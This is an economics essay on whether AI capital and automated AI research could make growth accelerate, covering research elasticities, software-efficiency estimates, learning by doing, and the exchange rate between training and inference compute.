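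This choice does not change the threshold for accelerating growth. For other values of β, the elasticity is βλ/(φ − λ). Adding β gives a total above 1 exactly when β is above 1 − λ/φ, which is again 0.68 with these numbers. Two studies could therefore report capital elasticities of 0.32 and 0.48 and still agree on whether growth would accelerate.

Trammell and Korinek use the same formula for an economy in which machines do the research but people are still needed to make goods. Capital then grows in line with output, and population growth still limits the economy in the long run. In their version, where A multiplies only labor, automating research raises the steady growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half if λ/φ is one third. If 0.32 is instead an elasticity of total factor productivity, growth in output per person rises from 0.46 to 0.84 times population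 growth. Growth would still die away if the population stayed constant.

The elasticity becomes very sensitive to λ and φ as λ approaches φ. With λ = 1, reducing φ from 3.1 to 1.5 raises the elasticity from 0.48 to 2. If λ exceeds φ, so that r is above 1, there is no finite elasticity, and A grows faster and faster even if the capital stock stays fixed. Nothing in the economy-wide data suggests an r that high, but research on AI software may be different.

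### Estimates for AI software

Improvements in AI software reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance or make new kinds of performance possible. If AI systems do the research on AI, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models this loop with an equation of the same form as the one above. With hardware fixed, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−φ), where A now stands for software quality. Progress accelerates if λ exceeds φ, that is, if r is above 1. This requirement is stricter than the one for the whole economy because investment contributes nothing when hardware is fixed.

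Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first and about 1.7 in the second.

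Forethought estimates r as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of accumulated research. Most of its figures come from Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for problems in logic | 3.5 |
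| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing the median improvement of algorithms on large problems, 28% a year, by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The image recognition data are the most relevant to modern AI, but they measure the computation needed to train a system, not to run it. More efficient training leads to more capable systems rather than more of them, and nobody knows exactly how many extra researchers a more capable system is equivalent to. Forethought suggests that improvements made after training might double r, and that new capabilities might double it again. Its best guess is an r between 1 and 4.

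All these fields had rapidly growing computing power, which may explain much of their progress. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and some algorithms are useful only at a scale that earlier hardware could not reach. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. This range spans the threshold and is based more on judgment than on measurement.

A newer calculation also gives a value near the threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of all research inputs, each weighted by its share of spending. They assume efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

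The value of r depends heavily on the figure used for efficiency growth. If research effort triples each year, an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year gives an r of 2.1, while an estimate of 1.5-fold growth for small models gives 0.4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, which would make r about 1.7. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they do not know how much such computing costs relative to everything else. Including it would make research effort grow faster and lower r.

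Spending shares also show how much fixed hardware could matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If research responds to each input in proportion to its cost, doubling the number of automated researchers without adding chips for experiments increases research effort by only 26%. This reduces an r of 1 to an effective r of about one third, so progress slows.

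Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If the computing power needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, fixed hardware is not an obstacle and r stays at 1. Two economists tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive, so we can't tell from existing data which of these cases holds.

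The sum β + r for the whole economy should not use a software r of 1 or 1.4, because that r describes only the efficiency of AI programs, which is one part of total factor productivity. Doubling that efficiency would do little for the strength of steel or the yield of a wheat field. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the two levels with a model in which several research sectors improve one another and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, so software does not have to pass the threshold alone. In the paper's simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and automates 5% of the work in other sectors. This result assumes that trends in AI progress continue, but it shows how much a fast-improving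 sector can add to an economy with a low average r.

### The capital share of research

Research in which people use a lot of equipment falls between research by people and research by machines, so only part of r applies to capital. If capital accounts for a share κ (kappa) of research spending and each input contributes in proportion to its cost, the elasticity of A to capital is κ × r.

In most fields κ is small. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, by Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, reports that American universities spend about 4% of their direct research budgets on equipment and software. The share is between 3% and 20% in most of science and engineering. A study of Belgian companies found a share below 15%. With κ at 10%, doubling capital would raise A by about 2%.

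Besiroglu and colleagues estimated what the share would be for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. They collected models published between 2012 and 2021 for two standard computer vision tasks, classifying images and detecting objects. For each model, they measured the computing power used and estimated the skill of its creators from their publication records. They compared models from the same period to see how much each input improved performance. In the combined sample of 136 models, 1% more computing power went with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human skill went with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress.

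An efficient company would divide its budget in proportion to these effects. Depending on the version of the estimate, computing should receive 29% to 44% of the budget, far more than equipment receives in most sciences. These figures may already be too low for leading AI companies, where salaries are about a third of the cost and computing could be up to two thirds. The estimates are based on computer vision papers from before 2022, most of which were written when experiments were much smaller.

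Besiroglu and colleagues predict that if all American research became this capital-intensive, productivity would grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% since 1948. This prediction depends heavily on their other assumptions. They keep the exponent on researchers at 2/5 while the exponent on capital rises, so research as a whole becomes more responsive to its inputs. They also assume that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimate. With r = 0.32 and no change in the total return to research, raising κ from 10% to 35% would increase the steady growth rate of output per person by only about 14%.

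Their parameters also imply that the model no longer has a steady growth rate once capital's share of research passes about 56%. Growth then accelerates, even though people still make the goods. A share of two thirds, as at the leading AI companies, would be above that limit if it applied to the whole economy. With r = 0.32, by contrast, even a share of 100% leads only to the sum of 0.62. The capital share of research is therefore informative only together with a value for r.

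The importance of capital in research also depends on how automated production is. If machines made everything and land received 5% of income, research would need to add only 0.05 to β, and a 16% capital share in research would be enough to do that. Some equipment-heavy sciences are already close to that share.

A large capital share does not mean that machines can replace the remaining researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues tested how easily computing can substitute for human skill and found an elasticity of substitution close to 1, which supports assuming constant shares. But their data include no research teams without people, so they provide little evidence about full automation.

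### If equipment already does the research

Some growth models already treat research as the work of capital. In these "lab equipment" models, an economy produces ideas by spending output on research. Human researchers are not a separate input, so automating research changes nothing in the model.

The models can make this assumption without predicting explosive growth because something else limits research. In many of them, the limit is creative destruction, an idea associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A company invests in a better product because it expects to profit until a rival improves on it. If innovations arrive too quickly, no company holds the lead long enough to recover its costs, and investment falls until the pace is profitable again. Trammell and Korinek even describe a model in which partial automation slows growth. Innovation in that model takes two steps, and AI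 speeds up only one. Companies then have less time to profit from the other step, so they invest less in it.

The market for language models gives the argument some support. Trammell notes that AI companies spend heavily on better models, but customers switch when a competitor soon releases an even better one. This has led some people to doubt that the investment can last. The theory also explains why growth has stayed roughly constant for a century while the number of researchers rose. The Jones model attributes this to ideas getting harder to find.

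Salaries and other costs besides equipment account for more than 80% of research spending in most sciences, so the claim that research already runs on equipment is false if taken literally. Economists adopted the assumption because it makes the models easier to solve, and never meant it as evidence about robots. Trammell calls the literal conclusion too extreme and considers the Jones model closer to the truth if one has to choose.

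Creative destruction could still limit research by machines, but only by limiting the profits of private companies, not what research can achieve. Governments could pay for research that no company finds profitable, or give inventors longer protection. Automation should also make each innovation cheaper, so a shorter period of profit would cover its cost. How far these forces would offset one another is an open question, and the models of creative destruction do not provide an estimate comparable to 0.32.

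Research may also have a speed limit. Bloom and colleagues' method yields only the ratio of λ to φ, which can be the same whether both are large or tiny. Trammell and Korinek consider the extreme case in which both are effectively zero and progress approaches a maximum rate that no number of researchers can exceed, perhaps because experiments have to follow one another. Machines would then bring progress closer to that rate but not past it, unless better technology also raised the maximum.

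Both objections weaken the effect of capital through A, but neither affects β. If machines make all the goods and A grows at a constant rate for whatever reason, the growth rate of output still rises in proportion to A. But the acceleration would be slow. If A rose by 1% a year, an automated economy would take about 70 years to double its growth rate.

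## Does doubling AI capital double the learning on each task?

Productivity rises with practice as well as research. Workers who have assembled a thousand aircraft need less time for the next one than workers who have assembled ten, even without new research. When AI systems do the work, they get the practice, and a larger stock of them gets more of it. How much this raises productivity depends on how many different tasks the practice is spread across, and a larger stock of machines may differ from a larger population in this respect.

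### Learning density

Let R be the effort that an economy puts into learning, through practice or research, and let N be the number of distinct tasks. Learning density, D, is the effort that each task receives:

D = R/N

If the effort is spread evenly and productivity responds to it with a constant elasticity b, then

productivity on each task = constant × D^b

This describes the long run, once accumulated experience has caught up with the current level of effort. "Learning density" is a descriptive label, not a standard term in economics, and the model is only an illustration. In their survey, Trammell and Korinek use a similar measure, the capital stock divided by the fraction of tasks that machines can perform, to calculate output rather than learning.

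A value for b comes from experience curves, which plot the cost of making something against the number of units made so far. The cost typically falls by about 20% each time that number doubles. The same inputs then produce 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much, and since 2^0.32 is 1.25, b is 0.32. The r for research, which comes from data on American research spending, is also 0.32. The match is a coincidence and isn't evidence for either value, because b comes from data on factory production.

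### Evidence from shipyards and aircraft factories

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer trace the idea to Theodore Wright, who conjectured in 1936 that the cost of a given airplane model at a given plant falls as a power of the cumulative number built. During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of nearly identical cargo ships, which let researchers follow the same process closely. Groth's lecture notes on growth theory, *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing* (2016), collect the main estimates.

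| Product | Fall in labor per unit with each doubling | b | Productivity gain from doubling density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, low end | 12% | 0.18 | 14% |
| Liberty ships, high end | 24% | 0.40 | 32% |
| Wartime ships, later statistical estimate | 16% | 0.26 | 20% |
| Airframes | 21% | 0.33 | 26% |

Groth uses an approximation that gives 0.17 to 0.35 for the Liberty ships, while the table gives the exact values. All four rows measure hours of labor, so a yard that saved hours but used as much steel and machinery as before raised its total factor productivity by less than the figure in the last column.

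Groth also describes the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which made no new investments for 15 years. Its output per hour of work still rose by almost 2% a year, or about a third in total. With a b of 0.32, a gain of this size requires accumulated experience to grow to about two and a half times its starting level. A plant that had already produced at a steady rate for ten years would reach that level after 15 more years at the same rate.

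Such curves alone can't prove that production lowers costs, though economists and governments have often treated them as proof, as Lafond and colleagues note, and have subsidized young industries for that reason. Suppose costs in an industry fall by 3.2% a year for reasons unrelated to practice, while its cumulative output grows by 10% a year. The plot will show a b of 0.32 even though practice contributed nothing. Lower costs also increase sales, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in output. The wartime ships are better evidence than most because the government ordered them for the war, not because they had become cheap. Horndal is also useful because new equipment cannot explain the improvement there.

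### From Arrow to models of AI

*The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) brought the experience curve into growth theory. According to *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (Romer, 1986), a firm's productivity in Arrow's model rises with the cumulative investment of its whole industry, because firms make discoveries as they invest and produce, and those discoveries soon become public. Cumulative net investment is the capital stock, so Groth writes the assumption as A = K^b, where b is the elasticity of productivity with respect to capital.

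Learning did not lead to accelerating growth because people still did most of the work. In Groth's version, A multiplies only labor. With an exponent of 0.7 on labor and a b of 0.32, learning adds 0.22 to capital's direct effect of 0.3, for a total of 0.52. Returns to capital therefore still diminish, and long-run growth in output per person requires a growing workforce. If machines do all the work, the same experience curve adds 0.32 to a direct effect of about 1.

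Romer dropped the assumption of diminishing returns and treated knowledge as a capital good whose marginal product can rise as it accumulates. Growth can then speed up even with a constant population. The growth rate has an upper limit in Romer's model, because doubling the inputs to research less than doubles the new knowledge. As evidence, Romer compared the countries that had led the world in productivity. Output per hour did not grow in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1785. It grew by 1.4% a year in Britain from 1820 to 1890 and by 2.3% a year in the United States from 1890 to 1979. This pattern is compatible with Romer's theory, but also with any theory in which a growing population finds more ideas.

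Four years later, Romer (1990) retreated from the claim that capital accumulation could sustain growth by itself. In the newer regressions, higher investment went with a lower marginal product of capital, so any learning that came with investment was too weak to cancel diminishing returns. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out learning altogether. Groth reaches a similar conclusion from the shipyards. Even if learning that spreads between industries were as large as learning inside the yards, b for the whole economy would probably not exceed two thirds, which is below the 1 that Romer's original result requires.

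Neither finding is strong evidence against increasing returns in an automated economy. In a human economy, learning has to raise capital's total effect from 0.3 to 1 to reach the threshold for increasing returns. In an automated economy, the direct effect is already close to 1, so even a b at the bottom of the shipyard range would raise the total above the threshold.

An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey applies learning by doing to AI directly, in a model inspired by the economist Robin Hanson. Nobody does research in this model. Machines become more productive as a by-product of output:

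Y = (A × K)^a × L^(1−a)

growth rate of A = c × A^(−φ) × Y^λ

Here a is the fraction of tasks that machines perform, and r = λ/φ as before. In the long run, output grows (1 − a)/(1 − a − ra) times as fast as the workforce. If r is 0.32 and the workforce grows by 1% a year, output grows by about 1.2% a year when machines perform 30% of tasks and by about 3.9% when they perform 70%. Growth no longer settles at a constant rate once a exceeds 1/(1 + r), which is about 76% when r is 0.32.

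By this arithmetic, acceleration could start well before full automation. But in the production function, abundant machines make up for scarce people fairly easily. If the remaining human tasks are essential and machines cannot make up for them, the threshold for acceleration is much higher than 76%.

### More people compared with more AI capital

None of these models distinguishes practice on old tasks from practice on new ones. This matters because a larger population tends to divide work into more tasks. Suppose the number of tasks grows as population^η, where η lies between 0 and 1. Total effort grows in proportion to population, so density (effort per task) grows only as population^(1−η), and productivity on each task grows as population^(b(1−η)).

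With b = 0.32 and an illustrative η of 0.5, doubling the population multiplies both the number of tasks and the density by 1.41, so people become about 12% more productive at each task. Doubling AI capital on a fixed set of tasks doubles the density, which makes the machines 25% more productive at each task. At η = 1, the number of tasks grows in proportion to the population, so density does not change.

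This comparison leaves out what people gain from dividing work more finely. Romer observes that most economists since Adam Smith, whose famous example was a pin factory, had explained increasing returns by specialization, and that Arrow avoided the subject by relying on new knowledge instead. The two gains can exist side by side. If a 1% increase in the number of tasks raises productivity by v% with density held fixed, the full effect of population has an elasticity of

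b(1 − η) + vη

When v equals b, the elasticity is b for any value of η, and doubling the population brings the same 25% gain as doubling AI capital. If the small gains from trade between similar countries are a fair guide to the benefits of variety, doubling the population brings a gain of only about 15%. Even the sign of v is uncertain. In the earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, additional tasks raise output if their products can replace one another fairly easily, and lower it if every product is indispensable.

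There is some reason to think that v is not far below b. People would have little reason to invent new specialties if they lost more from reduced practice than they gained from variety. But a person who founds a new specialty may profit from it while drawing talent away from older fields, and other people bear part of that loss. An economy can therefore divide its work too finely. Without a measurement of v, the figures of 12% and 25% show only that capital has an advantage in practice per task, not that it is twice as effective as population.

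One could also start from the measured response to population instead of from b. An r of 0.32 estimated from the American economy already includes any spreading of effort more thinly across new tasks. If η is 0.5 and variety brings no benefit, b would have to be 0.64 to produce that r, and doubling AI capital would raise productivity by 56%. But a b of 0.64 means that costs fall by 36% with each doubling of experience, far more than in the shipyards or the aircraft factories. Variety probably brings some benefit or η is lower, and 25% is the more cautious figure for AI.

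Historical data on machines point in the direction the model predicts. Jones and Tonetti find that, on individual tasks in the American economy, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labor. At that rate, machines double their productivity relative to people in about 23 years. Practice may be one reason, but companies also choose to automate the tasks at which machines are improving quickly, and decades of research on computers would also have raised machines' relative productivity.

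### Whether copies pool what they learn

Doubling AI capital doubles the learning on each task only if the new machines and the old ones learn from each other. If a company that uses robots to weld car bodies doubles its fleet and shares what each robot learns with all the others, the practice behind each weld doubles. If a rival builds an equal fleet instead and keeps its data secret, neither fleet has more practice to learn from than the first had alone, so productivity doesn't rise. Patents, trade secrets and national borders could put the actual productivity gain anywhere between 0 and 25%.

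Whether learning can be pooled also depends on where it is stored. A new plant may improve because its managers make better decisions, its workers become more skilled or engineers debug its equipment, and Jovanovic (1995) says the reason varies from case to case. A welder's skill is lost to the plant when the welder leaves, but an AI system's skill is software that its owner can copy to every other machine, though adjustments that suit one worn machine tool may be useless on the next. Copying skills is different from the savings that come from training a model once and running it many times.

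Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked Trammell whether growth would benefit more from a tenfold increase in population or from everyone sharing their tacit knowledge, the skills that are hard to write down. Trammell expected the larger population to help more. As evidence, Trammell cited bankers who work 80 hours a week, each of whom has the knowledge that two people in 40-hour jobs would hold separately. These bankers earn more than twice as much as they would in a 40-hour job, but less than four times as much.

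With a b of 0.32, doubling the hours would multiply output by 2.5, which is within Trammell's range. Any b between 0 and 1 would fit that range, so this isn't a real test. Ho objected that pooling knowledge across a whole economy goes far beyond pooling two working weeks. Trammell accepted the point but doubted that most people need most other people's knowledge. The density model restricts learning in the same way, since practice at welding improves only welding.

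A more basic doubt is whether AI systems learn from their work at all. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek suggest that generative AI has advanced so quickly because developers found ways to use the vast pool of data on the internet. They argue that further large advances will require developers to gather and continuously update data on much of what people learn at work. If so, running more copies produces learning only if somebody records the experience and trains on it. Binder, writing in August 2026, lists continual learning among the abilities an AI system would need to do all remote work, and considers current systems far from that goal. These are informed judgments, and neither source measures how quickly a deployed system improves with use.

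AI systems also need far more data than people do to acquire a comparable skill. Trammell and Korinek suggest that if AI needs about 10,000 times as much data and that requirement keeps halving every year, it could learn as efficiently as people within one to two decades. A constant gap would make each hour of practice less valuable but leave the elasticity unchanged, because doubling the hours would still raise productivity by 25%. A shrinking gap has the same effect as extra capital, because a system that needs half as much data learns twice as much from the same work.

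If deployed systems learned nothing from use, b would be zero for practice, no matter how large the fleet is. Capital could then raise productivity only through deliberate research, and r would be the only relevant elasticity.

### Duplicated experience

According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, a commentary on Arrow's 1962 paper, Arrow concluded from psychological theories of learning that people learn from solving new problems but not from repeating old ones. Many later models leave out this distinction. AI systems that process the same insurance form a billion times will meet few new problems after the first million. Groth raises a similar difficulty about industries, whose experience overlaps, so it cannot simply be added up.

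Suppose that when the number of machines doubles, the new machines add only half as much useful experience as the original ones. Useful experience then rises by 50% instead of 100%, and productivity by about 14% instead of 25%. Identical copies could add less than people would, because they would tend to make the same mistakes and notice the same things. But a company that controls a million copies can have each one try a different method, which would be hard to do with a million independent craftsmen. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the work. A delivery robot encounters new streets and weather every day, while an assembly-line robot may encounter nothing new after its first month.

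### A growing list of tasks

AI capital's advantage over people in this comparison depends on the assumption that machines perform a fixed set of tasks, which is unrealistic while automation is under way. If the capital stock doubles while the fraction of tasks that machines perform rises from 25% to 50%, capital per task stays the same. However, machines may be able to start from what people have recorded about the new tasks.

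The list of tasks may keep growing after full automation too. Trammell and Korinek note that people now do countless tasks that were inconceivable a century ago, and that new occupations such as web developer and data scientist have replaced some of the work lost to machines. They argue that new tasks cannot keep people ahead of machines forever, because human abilities are finite and machines that match all of them could also do the new tasks. But the machines would still have to divide their practice among more tasks. If AI capital expanded the list as fast as people do, with an η of 0.5, its gain through density would also fall to 12%, and the benefits of variety would add to that.

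Keeping the list fixed gives the fastest growth in density but also the strongest reason to expect b to fall. Groth points out that learning within a single production line tends to slow and eventually stop. Whole economies keep learning because companies keep introducing new products, each of which starts a new curve with much still to learn. Machines that made nothing but Liberty ships would eventually have very little left to learn about them, and another doubling of practice would bring much less than 25%.

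### Measuring AI capital and waiting for experience

National accounts measure capital in dollars, but practice depends on the work that machines do. According to *The industrial explosion*, the computing power that a dollar's worth of AI chips provides doubles about every two years, and the performance of robot technology may double every one to four years. Suppose a company replaces its chips after two years and spends twice as much on the new ones. It then has four times the computing power. If practice also quadruples, productivity rises by 56%, and comparing this with the doubling in dollars gives an elasticity of 0.64 instead of 0.32. The higher figure overstates the effect of capital because part of the gain came from better chips, which are a form of technical progress.

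Computing power is a better measure than dollars, but it is imperfect because developers often use extra computing to let a system think longer about each problem. A system that uses ten times as much computing per task may do each task better, but it completes no more tasks and gets no more practice. The best measure is the number of tasks completed, adjusted for how many were new.

The full 25% also takes time, because doubling the machines today does not double the experience they accumulated in the past. If effort has been growing at a steady rate g and suddenly doubles, accumulated experience after t years is

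2 − e^(−gt)

times what it would otherwise have been. The 11% gain that takes 50 years in a population growing by 1% a year would take only seven months at the recent growth rate of the stock of AI chips. The reason is that most of a fast-growing fleet's experience is recent, so the old experience soon matters little. In the automated economy that Binder describes, where output doubles every year, half of all accumulated experience would always be less than a year old.

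Binder's estimate leaves out any savings from producing at greater volume, so gains from practice would add to it. It also leaves out the rising cost of extracting raw materials, which would reduce it.

Some lessons take more than seven months to learn, however large the fleet is. A million construction robots can build a million roofs in a summer, but it will take 20 years to see which designs last that long.

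### Limits on parallel research

Trammell's point that engineers can achieve only so much in five minutes, however many there are, is a general form of this problem. Ho suggested that, similarly, OpenAI could not have sped up research without limit by running a trillion copies of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Trammell replied that GPT-3 could not do research on its own, so a closer comparison would be a fixed group of human researchers assisted by ever more copies. Extra copies would soon stop helping in that case too.

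Trammell and Korinek express the idea as

growth rate of A = h(A) × f(K)

where f(K) rises with the capital that does research but never exceeds some maximum. For illustration, let f(K) be K/(K + H), where H is the amount of capital at which research reaches half its maximum speed. Starting from H, doubling the capital raises the speed by a third, and doubling it again raises it by only a fifth. If the first of these increases eventually leaves accumulated experience a third higher, productivity on each task rises by 10% instead of 25%. At a much larger scale, another doubling would add almost nothing.

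The other term, h(A), allows better technology to raise the ceiling. Trammell believes the ceiling comes largely from slow communication between human brains. If so, language, writing and the internet have already raised it, and some of the growth that economists attribute to other causes may have come from better cooperation. Larger and better integrated AI systems could raise the ceiling much faster.

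AI development has already benefited from something similar. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2009 finding that graphics chips could do much more of a system's training in parallel, and the steady growth in the size of chips since then. Trammell extends the argument to a computer the size of Jupiter, which could be worth much more than two computers of half that size. The speed of light would make further integration pointless only at still larger distances.

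The standard research equation could therefore be wrong in either direction. Trammell and Korinek say the shape of h(A) is a matter for speculation. The case for larger minds is strongest where the slow step is thinking or coordination, as in mathematics or software design. In crop research, a larger mind could plan a better trial and learn more from the results, but the crop would still take a season to grow.

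## Increasing returns from training once and running many copies

Research and practice raise productivity by adding to what an economy knows. AI systems have a further source of increasing returns that human workers lack, and it doesn't depend on new ideas. Every person has to learn a job separately, so training twice as many people costs about twice as much, whereas a company can train an AI model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI notes that companies often train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

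A trained model is nonrival, like the formula for oral rehydration therapy. Better training improves every copy, however many there are. With more chips, a company can both run more copies and train a better model for all of them.

### Deriving the production function

Epoch AI derives a production function from two assumptions. Let T be the computation used to train a model and I the computation used to run it (inference). Output, f(T, I), could be lines of code of a certain quality.

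The first assumption is that doubling inference with the same model doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. The second is that a company can make up for less training with more inference. If it divides T by x, it can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

The parameter c determines how much more inference a model needs to make up for less training. A model with a tenth of the training needs ten times as much inference to do the same work if c is 1, and about three times as much if c is 0.5.

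Since the second assumption holds for any x, one can set x equal to T. Training then shrinks to a single unit, and output equals f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, output is proportional to inference when training is fixed, so

output = constant × I × T^c

Doubling both training computation T and inference computation I multiplies output by 2^(1+c), which is 4 when c is 1. Epoch AI's example starts with 10^26 operations for training and the same number for inference. Running twice as many copies doubles output. Training the model with twice as much computation makes each unit of inference twice as productive, which doubles output again. Total computation doubles from 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations, and output quadruples.

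### Why c is larger than 0.32

If fixed fractions of the chips do training and inference, T and I both grow in proportion to the stock of chips, K, and output is proportional to K^(1+c). The 1 in the exponent is the direct effect of having more chips, and c is the capital elasticity of productivity. Doubling the stock would double output per chip if c were 1, but raise it by only 25% if c were 0.32, the economy-wide elasticity. New chips can run copies immediately, but the gain from training comes only after the company has trained a new model on them.

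The two elasticities measure different things. The 0.32 is the return to looking for new ideas, which have become harder to find, whereas a larger training run can use methods that engineers already know. The 0.32 is also an average for a whole economy, including farms and building sites, while c describes only the work of AI models. The two effects can add together, because some of the extra chips could be used to look for better training methods.

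### Measurements from before reasoning models

The original evidence for c comes from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. They studied several ways to shift computation between training and inference while holding performance constant.

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than would minimize the cost of training. The smaller model is cheaper to run. Pruning also shrinks a model, by removing its least important connections and training it again. Other techniques use more computation at run time. A game-playing program can search through more possible moves before each turn, and a language model can attempt a problem many times and submit its best answer.

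| Technique | Training | Inference | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16 times more | 5 times less | 0.6 |
| Pruning, largest models tested | 5 times more | 10 times less | 1.4 |
| Search in the board game Hex, weak play | 10 times less | 40 times more | 1.6 |
| Search in Hex, strong play | 40 times more | 13 times less | 0.7 |
| Repeated attempts, costly to check | 10 times less | 28 times more | 1.45 |
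| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more | 2 |

The row for problems with easily checked answers, such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests, comes from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which reprints the 2023 results. This row is the least certain, because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated over twice the range of their data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

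Epoch AI summarizes these results as a c of around 1, with substantial uncertainty. That is a fair midpoint, but the right value depends on the case. For a company that already trains its models heavily and wants to train them more, the relevant rows are those where training increases. Overtraining is the most widely used of those techniques, and it has the lowest c in the table. For example, Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 8 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 890 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 usually recommended to minimize training cost.

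*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested overtraining and repeated attempts together. It fitted a scaling law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then compared models given the same compute for training and the same compute for inference. A model with 37 million parameters could make about 24 attempts with the compute the largest model needed for one. On a set of simple reasoning problems, it found the right answer 58% of the time, against 18% for the best model trained by the usual rule. Small overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. These results show that the techniques can reinforce each other, but they don't give a value for c. The models were tiny by current standards, and the scoring counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes that somebody can recognize the right answer.

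### Measurements on reasoning models

Since late 2024, the leading models have worked through problems in long chains of reasoning before answering. The 2023 report had too little data to measure an exchange rate for this technique. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) found that early reasoning models improved as much on three science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more initial training. Part of that gain came from longer reasoning and part from the new training that taught models to reason this way, so the estimate does not isolate c.

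That new training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and adjusts towards whatever produced correct answers. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), estimated its exchange rate from charts that OpenAI published. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, which makes c about 0.5. The successor, o3, had about ten times as much reinforcement learning and matched o1 with a third of the tokens, which gives the same value.

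Ord uses a c of 1.5 for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. This figure is based on the 2023 report and an earlier study of Hex, so it is not independent confirmation from newer models.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was nevertheless cheap at first because companies had done so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training by only 9% and cuts the inference needed for a given result to a third. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large but saves the same proportion of inference, so c with respect to all training is then about 0.6.

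Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects mainly that the data are thin. OpenAI's chart had few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better algorithms can also make reinforcement learning much more effective, and in smaller-scale experiments one method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope would raise Ord's figure from 0.5 to 1.

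*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) makes a broader comparison, grouping models by the computation used to train them. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the best models in one group used about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. On a test of reasoning about long documents, the difference was about tenfold.

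These figures are in tokens, and a smaller model needs less computation per token. If the models with a tenth of the training were also about three times smaller, as the usual rule for sizing models implies, they used only about 4.5 times as much computation on GPQA Diamond as the others, and c is about 0.7. The models also came from different developers and dates. If the more heavily trained ones also used better methods, some of their advantage came from research, and c is even lower.

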